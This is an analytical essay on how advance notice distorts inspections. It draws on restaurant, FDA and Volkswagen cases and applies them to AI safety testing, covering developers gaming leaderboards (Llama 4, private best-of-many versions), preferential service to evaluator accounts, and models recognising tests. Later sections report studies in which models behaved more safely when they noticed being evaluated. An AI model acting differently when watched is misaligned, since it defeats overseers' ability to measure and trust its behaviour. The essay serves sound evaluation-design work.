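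In Florida records from 2003 to 2010, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than those who had been there before. The paper attributes this partly to restaurants learning what a familiar inspector cares about and partly to inspectors paying less attention on later visits.

Some evidence favors announced inspections. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* presents them as a promising way to get managers to control food safety themselves, and contrasts restaurants that had an announced visit with others where serious violations did not decline. This is plausible, since a manager who knows the inspector is coming can be there to ask questions. However, this supports using announced visits to teach managers, not to measure how a kitchen normally runs.

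*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial of inspections targeting illegal fish sales in Chile. Mystery shoppers checked what vendors did when no inspector was present. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than visits on a regular schedule. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the inspectors' habits faster and got better at hiding the fish.

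This can be reconciled with the air pollution study, where Zou found little or no gap around monitors that ran every third day or every day. A monitor that runs every day leaves no unwatched time to exploit. Frequent inspections still leave vendors unwatched between visits, and they give vendors more chances to learn. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* reports that infrequent, unpredictable inspection was the most cost-effective option, and that the fisheries service later made its visits less predictable.

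### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspected domestic drug factories without notice, but it gave foreign factories making medicines for Americans up to 12 weeks' notice. The US Government Accountability Office warned that this may have let them fix problems before inspectors arrived. Eban (2019), a journalist who investigated the generic drug industry for a decade, describes the FDA's trial of short-notice and unannounced inspections in India in 2014 and 2015.

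The first unannounced visit was to a plant owned by Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company. The FDA had planned it for a Monday in January 2014, but an official feared a leak and moved it to Sunday. Two investigators walked into the quality control laboratory and found dozens of workers backdating records for the next day's inspection. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. Another company had perfect paperwork for sterility testing, but the samples did not exist and the laboratory was fake.

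During the programme, the share of inspections that ended in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent. Eban does not give the counts behind that figure, and the before-and-after comparison had no control group. The choice of inspectors could also have affected the result. In 2024 a committee of Congress complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" between FDA inspectors in India and China, according to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*. The notebook and the fake laboratory are stronger evidence than the percentage, because a stricter inspector can't account for them.

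The FDA ended the programme in July 2015 without explaining why and went back to giving notice. It started a new pilot in India in March 2022, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022, since updated). This time it planned a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced visits, Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported. In January 2025 the agency was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. It announced an expansion of unannounced visits that May and carried out more of them in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

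When the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories, it said that it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as in the United States, despite giving foreign factories advance notice. This comparison can't separate the effect of notice from other differences between foreign and American factories.

### Volkswagen

American regulators approve a new car partly on the basis of a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States, from the 2009 to 2015 model years, with software that hid their normal emissions during this test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been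 running, and then switched on the car's full pollution controls. On the road it reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions while studying diesel cars in ordinary use. In 2013 they fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on public roads, one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept to the limit on the road, so the equipment was not just reading too high.

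Volkswagen blamed its diesel cars' high on-road emissions on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that the update had helped only a little. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation, the company admitted that the cars had software designed to cheat emissions tests. It later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had this software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

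Volkswagen's software detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test, so the company did not need advance notice. A surprise visit to a dealer, followed by the usual laboratory test, would have found nothing wrong. The researchers succeeded because they measured the car under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

### How to tell the three effects apart

Any of the three effects could produce a good score on an announced test, so an evaluator needs more measurements to tell them apart. Suppose Plumbline's finding that 9 per cent of Tilly's answers about medicines were unsafe came from an unannounced test. Plumbline then announces a second test, and the rate falls to 3 per cent. Some months later it runs a third test, unannounced and with new questions of the same difficulty.

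A rate of 3 per cent on the third test would mean that the whole six-point improvement had lasted, 5 per cent that four points of it had, and 9 per cent that none had. A rate above 9 per cent would suggest that Orrin had relaxed, as the Arizona kitchens did. Chatbots may also be getting safer without warnings. If the third test gives 5 per cent, and similar chatbots whose makers got no warning improved by one point over the same months, only about three of the four points would be due to the warning.

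A later test cannot distinguish temporary improvement from concealment, because the rate goes back up in both cases. To tell them apart, Plumbline has to know what ordinary customers received during the announced test. Some researchers in other industries got this kind of information from an independent source, such as satellites, mystery shoppers or equipment on a moving car. Plumbline could get it by asking the same questions at the same time through a second account that Orrin does not know about.

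| Effect of the warning | Announced test | Ordinary customers during that test | Later surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | Better | Better | Still better |
| Temporary improvement | Better | Better | Back to the old level, or worse |
| Concealment | Better | No better | No better |

Suppose each account asks 400 questions, and the known account gets 12 unsafe answers while the hidden one gets 36. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The gap would not prove that Orrin meant to deceive anyone, since companies often test different versions on different customers. Plumbline would need to repeat the comparison with several accounts and ask Orrin for an explanation.

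### What carries over to AI

The size of the response to advance notice seems to depend on what is at stake and how easily behaviour can be changed. Danish hospitals faced no consequences from the result and performed about equally well with or without notice. Counties close to breaking the pollution limit reacted far more than clean ones, and in Las Vegas most of the difference came from problems that could be fixed quickly. A public rating can lose a company customers, and a developer can change some of a chatbot's behaviour very quickly. The Danish result is therefore probably a poor guide to AI ratings, and the restaurant studies are probably a better one.

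The effect of a warning also depends on which details it includes. The Danish hospitals in the surprise group knew that an inspection was coming but had the wrong date, and in Chile the regular schedule helped the vendors. If Plumbline tells Orrin only that it will test Tilly at some point this year, Orrin has a reason to keep Tilly safe all year. Knowing the exact week would make it much easier for Orrin to change Tilly only temporarily.

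AI testing differs from restaurant inspection in one way that favours notice. A kitchen must be cleaned every day, so standards slip after the inspector leaves, but a fix to a chatbot reaches every customer at once and usually stays until somebody removes it. Lasting improvement may therefore be more common in AI than in restaurants, at least where the safer behaviour has no drawbacks for the developer. If a stricter filter annoys customers or a more careful model is more expensive to run, the developer has a reason to undo the change after the test.

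AI is also harder to inspect than anything described above because the developer can change the system during the inspection. A hospital cannot retrain its staff after an inspector arrives, but a developer can alter a hosted system in minutes by changing its filter, its hidden instructions or the model that answers, and can reverse the change the same evening. It can also limit the change to a single account. The tester may see no sign of this, because the app looks the same and the developer controls any version label it displays. Comparing answers from different days does not help much either, since chatbots' answers vary anyway.

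Regulators could take apart Volkswagen's cars, which contained the software, and FDA investigators could open the drawers in the Ranbaxy laboratory. Tilly runs on Orrin's computers, which Plumbline, as a consumer group, has no right to search, so it can only send questions and read the answers. Keeping the test secret is only a partial solution, because the questions themselves may reveal that it is a test.

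## How AI developers and models respond to a test they know about

A developer that knows about a test can enter a special version of its product, try many versions privately and publish only the best score, treat the evaluator's account better than other accounts, or fix the product just before the test. The model may also recognise a test from the questions alone. The best evidence of how developers respond comes from a popularity ranking, but they could use the same tactics on a safety rating.

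### A version made for the leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena uses the votes to score each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version". The standard version, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later.

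The operator released more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, this version fell from second to fifth, so style explained part of its success. The Decoder also warns that scores on this leaderboard are often very close, so the difference in quality between the two versions may be smaller than the thirty places between them suggest.

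Meta had a partial defence, because the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the operator replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. He may not have known this first-hand, since he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). But his account fits what happened on the leaderboard.

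A company could do the same in a safety rating. If Plumbline asked Orrin for access to its chatbot, Orrin could supply a version of Tilly that refuses every medical question. That version would score very well, but no customer would put up with it. Plumbline avoids this by testing the product it buys.

### Many private versions and one published score

Meta had also tested many other versions on the leaderboard before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models under test, they collected more contests from January to March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about who they were. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

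A developer could test private versions of a model at the same time, see the scores and release only the one it preferred, without having to publish the others. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test privately. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

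They also tried the tactic themselves. In March 2025 they entered the same small Cohere model twice without telling the operator that the two entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

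A developer can gain from private testing even if all its versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Suppose ten versions have the same true score, and the errors in their measured scores follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is called the standard error. Each version has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above the true score. The chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50 per cent. So about half the time, the best of the ten scores at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it scores 1.54 standard errors too high.

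| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The same thing happens with a safety score. Suppose ten versions of Tilly each give unsafe answers 9 per cent of the time, and Orrin tries each on 1,000 separate prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is about 0.9 percentage points, and the best-scoring version will appear to fail about 7.6 per cent of the time. Orrin could publish that figure without having made Tilly any safer. If Plumbline tested the chosen version on new prompts, the measured rate would average 9 per cent.

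### The operator's reply

Arena, the operator, disputed much of the study in *Our response*. It said the difference between the two scores for the identical model was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since the margins were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. Two equal models would then differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of this noise.

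Arena has a stronger case about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give two estimates from simulations, about 100 points from testing ten versions (in their summary of findings) and about 50 points from testing twenty (in the main text). For equal versions, the first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two estimates do not fit the same assumptions. Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. By the arithmetic above, that implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points from 27 equal versions.

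In practice, versions of a model differ in quality, so choosing the best one can also bring a real improvement. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. This view is reasonable if customers get the chosen model, but the model voters like best may not be the safest.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple versions, which suggests the earlier policy was not entirely clear.

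### How the leaderboard's rules have changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions each provider could test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test multiple versions anonymously, receive the scores privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete.

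The rules on scores from private tests have become stricter. In 2025 the operator planned to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Now the score of any model tested anonymously remains "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes. This removes much of the score inflation due to luck, although the rules don't specify whether the early votes still count. If they do, and there are as many new votes as early ones, half the inflation remains.

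Arena's rules also address what happened with Llama 4. A developer may get a score for a model shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Developers cannot pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun. They may still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, so they have some room to tailor an entry.

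The rule about new votes is the most useful of these for a safety rating. If Orrin uses Plumbline's practice items to choose among versions, Plumbline should base the published score only on questions it asks the released version.

### Better service for a known account

A developer that recognises the evaluator's account can give that account alone a better model, a stricter filter or a less busy computer. Artificial Analysis, which also measures how fast companies' models respond, forbids this in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Providers may not identify its traffic and serve it differently, whether they recognise it by account, internet address, content or pattern of use. They may not give it reserved hardware or a different model from the one they advertise. They may make improvements that are available to every customer.

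Artificial Analysis uses ordinary accounts to check whether providers treat its known accounts differently. It runs some tests on anonymous accounts from the start. Where its main account is not anonymous, it opens a separate one, as an ordinary developer would, and sends the same requests through both. If the results differ materially, it investigates before drawing conclusions. It may then publish the ordinary account's results instead, remove the provider from its rankings, or announce publicly that the provider gave it unrepresentative service.

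A safety rater could copy this check. Sending identical requests to both accounts allows a direct comparison, but a provider that has seen the questions on the known account could recognise them on the hidden one. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by drawing its prompts from a large and varied set. Plumbline could also divide its questions at random between the two accounts so that no question goes to both, though it would then need more questions for the same precision.

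### Repairs timed for the test

A patch released just before a test is harder to judge than a special version because it may reach every customer, in which case comparing two accounts will not reveal it. Unannounced tests before and after the announced one can show whether the improvement lasts, but not why the developer changed the product. Developers update hosted models for many reasons, and Orrin could have planned a February update long before Plumbline wrote to it about a March test.

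### What an unannounced test can prevent

Testing through an ordinary account, without notice, prevents most of these tactics but not all of them.

| Response to the test | Effect of testing unannounced |
|---|---|
| Special version | Prevented, because the evaluator tests what customers get |
| Best of many private scores | Prevented for the evaluator's own score, since the developer cannot withdraw it |
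| Better service for the evaluator | Prevented unless the questions or pattern of use give the account away |
| Repair just before the test | Prevented if the developer cannot guess the date and subject |
| Model recognises the test | Not prevented |

Testing for a regularly published rating is harder to keep secret. If Plumbline publishes its table every June, Orrin can guess that the testing takes place in spring. Plumbline can make the timing harder to guess by varying the month or spreading the questions over the whole year. A test spread over a year measures an average of several versions of the model, so Plumbline would have to record the date of each reply and should not present the average as the current version's score.

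### Checking which model answered

Researchers have also tried to detect from the replies alone whether a provider is serving a different model from the one it advertises. They are mostly concerned with providers that switch to a cheaper model to save money. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers "benchmark evasion", in which a provider tries to pass a check by treating test questions differently, and randomised substitution, in which only some requests go to another model.

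It is difficult to detect when a provider is substituting another model for the one it advertises, because honest providers also alter the replies when they change how much randomness the model uses, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such changes from substitution. Its method is based on the idea that a change of settings shifts all the replies somewhat, whereas occasional substitution produces individual replies that would be very unlikely from the advertised model. The paper reports that the method detected even low rates of substitution with few questions, without falsely accusing honest providers too often.

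Outsiders can best check whether a company is serving the model it advertises when that model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download it, because they can then run a genuine copy for comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index in August for which it runs the official version of an open-weight model on its own computers and measures how much of the model's accuracy each hosting company preserves. Differences can come from compression or bugs as well as deliberate choices. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) had earlier described surprising differences in mathematics test results between companies hosting the same OpenAI model.

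Nobody outside Orrin has a genuine copy of Tilly, so Plumbline could not use a difference between two accounts to tell which version was the "real" one, if there is only one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test without being told by its developer. The signs include an artificial scenario, unusually tidy wording or a question like others it saw in training. Not telling the developer about a test therefore does not remove evaluation awareness. Even if Plumbline opens an account in a volunteer's name and pays with an ordinary card, Tilly could still recognise the test from its 400 questions.

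In October 2025, Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put the model in extreme situations where it could blackmail someone or attempt murder. Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment for much the same reason.

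Rates of evaluation awareness vary widely between models. Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's test on three Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The rate was 60 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, not to a more principled attitude. The test's scenarios threaten the model's goals or continued operation, so they are probably easier to recognise as tests than a question about painkillers.

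### Awareness that does not appear in the answer

An evaluator with a customer account can search the replies for remarks about being tested, but a model may represent a test internally without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for both signs in six open-weight models. They built a "probe", a simple measure of one pattern in a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. Given one prompt from a real conversation and one from a published honesty test, the probe identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model.

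The same models rarely mentioned a test in their written output. An AI grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies. The internal measure was also a poor predictor of which replies would mention a test.

The 70 per cent figure comes from the best-performing layer of each model, and choosing the best of many layers inflates a result, just as choosing the best of ten versions does. Probes pointing in random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way, which suggests that the result is not just luck. But real conversations and test questions also differ in subject and style, and the probe may partly have detected those differences.

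Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* appeared in April 2026. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Internal signs of awareness appeared in 6.8 per cent of individual turns and written signs in 1.1 per cent, while another 9.4 per cent were unclear, so someone reading only the output would have missed most of the awareness.

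A tool that Anthropic published in May 2026 translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Using it, researchers found unspoken awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of tests involving destructive code, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations, according to Live in the Future (2026). The low rate in real conversations matters because a tool that found suspicion everywhere could not distinguish tests from ordinary use. The translations can be wrong, so these figures are estimates.

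### How much awareness changes measured safety

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition matters, researchers have suppressed the internal signals associated with it and rerun the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one of the signals made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. It then misbehaved more often than unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unmodified Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other signals, or making random changes for comparison, had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably not just due to damage to the model.

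*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on this research, describes the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed a signal for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests less often and behaved worse. Some of its good behaviour in tests seems to have depended on noticing that the situation was artificial.

Anthropic's more recent assessment of the size of the effect is less worrying, but the trend is not. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested much more than earlier models did and could largely distinguish tests from real use internally. Anthropic described the effects on the model's behaviour so far as "only modest".

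Results from open-weight models also suggest that awareness of being tested raises safety scores. In May 2026, Goodfire published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by Aranguri and Bloom. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that newer models mentioned being tested more often and that this raised their measured safety.

Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models frame a suspected test in different ways, with different consequences, so a single rate of awareness can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying awareness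 in open models and found that the measures were barely correlated. A rater therefore cannot use a published awareness rate to subtract a fixed number of points from a safety score.

An outside group's most practical response is to make its questions more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic settings in which a model might be used, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary use and varying their form. Plumbline's pharmacists, for example, might have written a neat paragraph giving the patient's age, weight and exact dose, while a frightened person is more likely to misspell the drug and forget when they took it. If Tilly does worse on the messier version, the cause may be test awareness or the difficulty of the messier question. Plumbline should therefore have the pharmacists check that both versions contain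 the same essential facts.

### Measuring the notice effect

The notice effect is the score in an announced test minus the score in an unannounced one. Suppose Plumbline puts 1,000 prompts to Tilly in an announced test and finds 5 per cent of the answers harmful, then runs an unannounced test with 1,000 comparable prompts and finds 8 per cent harmful. The notice effect is minus 3 percentage points, which means that Tilly looked safer with notice.

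To see whether chance could explain this, Plumbline calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.011

The standard error is 1.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about minus 5.2 to minus 0.8 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the real effect could be less than one point or more than five.

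The calculation assumes that all the answers are independent. If each test instead used 100 different questions and asked each one ten times, the answers to the same question would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard error would almost double to 2.1 points. The interval would then run from about minus 7.1 to plus 1.1, so Plumbline could no longer rule out chance.

Detecting smaller effects requires far larger tests. Plumbline needs a little over 1,000 independent prompts in each test for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 5 per cent, and almost 11,000 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 7 per cent. A small notice effect could change the order of a close ranking and still be too expensive for a charity to measure.

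The 8 per cent figure may not be the rate that customers experience. If Tilly recognises both tests equally often, evaluation awareness lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. For example, ordinary patients might get harmful answers 10 per cent of the time. The unannounced score would then be two points too low because Tilly recognised the questions, and the announced score would be a further three points lower because Orrin knew about the test.

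### Other explanations for a difference

Even a statistically clear gap may have a cause other than notice. Most obviously, Orrin may have changed Tilly between the two tests, which is especially likely soon after a launch. When users complained about Llama 4's uneven quality in its first days, Meta's head of generative AI said the companies hosting it needed several days to get their systems working properly. Running both tests at the same time rules out this explanation, but it also hides any repair Orrin made for all customers because of the notice.

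Several other differences can produce a false notice effect:

- One test uses the app and the other the API. In Anthropic's own apps, prompts flagged by Claude Fable 5's safeguards went to Claude Opus 4.8, while the API refused them, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.
- The service malfunctions during one test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instability at the companies serving the models the biggest source of evaluation errors.
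- The accounts differ in country, age setting, subscription or saved conversations, or Orrin happens to be trying out a new version on some customers.
- The questions in one test are harder, or Tilly has already seen them.
- The graders change their standards. Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability after the company began accepting a differently worded form of answer, although the model was the same.

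Plumbline can control most of these by using the same kind of account and settings, assigning questions to the two tests at random, and mixing all the replies before the pharmacists grade them. It should also use several accounts of each kind.

To also count fixes made for all users, Plumbline could choose ten topics of similar difficulty, pick five at random and tell Orrin that it will test those five in March. It would then use hidden accounts to ask about all ten. If Tilly had improved more on the five announced topics than on the others since an earlier unannounced test, notice would be the likely reason. This method would underestimate the effect of notice if Orrin responded by making Tilly safer in general, since that would improve all ten topics. Giving notice to only some companies would avoid that problem, but with only six chatbots, ordinary differences between companies would hide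 the effect.

No published experiment appears to have measured the notice effect on the safety of a commercial AI system in this way, though developers or evaluators may have private results. The Llama 4 episode compared two different models, and Meta knew about the leaderboard in both cases. Studies that suppress a model's evaluation awareness don't vary what the developer knows. Artificial Analysis comes closest because it compares known accounts with ordinary ones, but its methodology gives no figures for how often or by how much they differ. Its comparison also mainly concerns speed and reliability, and a provider could give both accounts the same speed but filter their questions differently.

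## Sharing practice items and keeping test items secret

A developer that has seen sample questions can prepare for a test without knowing its date. Plumbline could publish 40 practice items in the autumn and test Tilly unannounced in the spring, or it could tell Orrin the exact week and share no items. Sharing items is therefore a separate decision from giving notice, with different benefits and different ways of making a score less reliable.

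### What developers learn from practice items

The description "questions about medicines" is vague. From the practice items, Orrin might learn that half the test concerns people who have already taken too much. If the items include the pharmacists' grading notes, Orrin might also learn that a reply fails unless it gives a poison control number. Orrin can then object that some of its customers live in countries without such a service, while Plumbline can still change the rule for all six chatbots. The objection would sound like an excuse if Orrin raised it after publication.

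Outsiders who can read the items also find mistakes. MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions, was for years one of the most widely quoted tests of AI models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions by hand across all 57 subjects and estimated that about 6.5 per cent of all its questions contained errors. They found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked. Practice items allow only part of this checking. Orrin can use them to spot a bad grading rule that affects many questions, but not a mistyped dose in one of the 400 held-out items.

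### How practice raises a score

The crudest way to raise a model's test score is to train it on the test items. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from much of the web and people copy published questions from site to site. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded questions from public tests. It then scored about as well on those tests as GPT-4, a far stronger model.

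A developer can also write new training examples that resemble the practice items. Suppose Plumbline's questions always name a drug, a dose and a time. Orrin could teach Tilly to give a cautious stock answer whenever a message includes all three. Tilly would do well on all 440 questions, including the 400 Orrin has never seen, but might respond no better than before to a frightened customer who writes "took too many of the white ones".

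Economists have studied how much an evaluator should reveal to people who will adapt to the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, review several of the economists' models. In one, the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results, so the person being judged has to work on everything. Most of the models favour some secrecy where people are likely to game the test, though this can change if they respond by improving rather than gaming it. Truong and colleagues would hide the questions, answer keys and scoring thresholds but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so.

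### AILuminate

AILuminate is the largest safety test that shares practice items and keeps test items secret. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that makes standard tests for the AI industry, and grades chatbots on their replies to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice. MLCommons bought 24,000 English prompts from three suppliers and divided them at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential. It also keeps its automated grader secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to block every reply that would fail.

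Developers can run the practice prompts with an open-source grader, or online with the private one, but may publish only official results under the MLCommons name. MLCommons' *Technical Users* recommends the practice test for "iterative in-house alignment" (adjusting a model and retesting it), but Ghosh and colleagues list a licence that forbids training on the sample set. A developer can comply with both by using the prompts to find weaknesses and then writing its own training examples, though this is hard to distinguish from tuning the model to the test. The downloadable tenth also carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it if they give credit.

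The website describes the downloadable prompts as a sample of the official test, while the paper places them in the practice set. The paper's version makes more sense, since an official prompt is no longer secret once anyone can download it.

MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to refuse selectively on the tested topics, or advertising a result for a system with different safeguards. Developers who break these rules risk a permanent ban. Enforcement appeared weaker in the first version of the benchmark, which had no signed agreements with developers against training on the sample prompts. Those prompts also lacked canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that can later be used to check whether a model was trained on them.

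A developer can use AILuminate's public grading rules to prepare for the test without seeing any prompts. A reply giving medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is correct. Adding "please consult a professional" to every such reply would therefore raise the score without making the advice more accurate. But critics can see this weakness only because MLCommons published the rule.

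In April, MLCommons (2026) announced a system for replacing prompts. It will retire a prompt when the data show a problem, such as nearly every model passing it or the prompt no longer separating good systems from bad ones. It will then substitute a reserve prompt, and commission new ones if a hazard category has a gap. MLCommons also wants more people to write prompts, including volunteers from its member organisations. Those members include AI developers, and staff of Google and Meta helped to write the AILuminate paper, so readers need to know who can open the official set. MLCommons does plan to record who wrote each prompt.

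MLCommons reports that 26 AI tests had a median score of 5 out of 100 for how well they should hold up over time, and that AILuminate scored 75. The scores come from BenchRisk, a framework MLCommons calls independent, although the AILuminate paper includes an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire. Given the wide gap, AILuminate is probably more durable than most tests, but its exact score deserves some caution.

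### ARC Prize

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning with visual puzzles, has two levels of secrecy for its test items. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its second series of puzzles has a public training set, 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, so those tasks pass through the developers' computers. It uses the private tasks for the final scores in a competition whose entries run without internet access, so outsiders should not see them.

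ARC Prize admits that its semi-private tasks may leak over time. It signs agreements that bar providers from keeping test data, and it releases a new series about once a year. It also tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores. Models should do better on public tasks, so if the difference shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

For the third series, Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 private. ARC Prize no longer treats scores on the public ones as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune systems to them. Its 2025 test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think supported this concern. The model used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. It had evidently learned the format, even if those particular puzzles were not in its training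 data.

### NIST's blind test data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids sending test questions to developers by having them submit their models instead. Its AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, accepts datasets from one group of participants and models from another, tests the models on data their developers have never seen, and publishes the results by name with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

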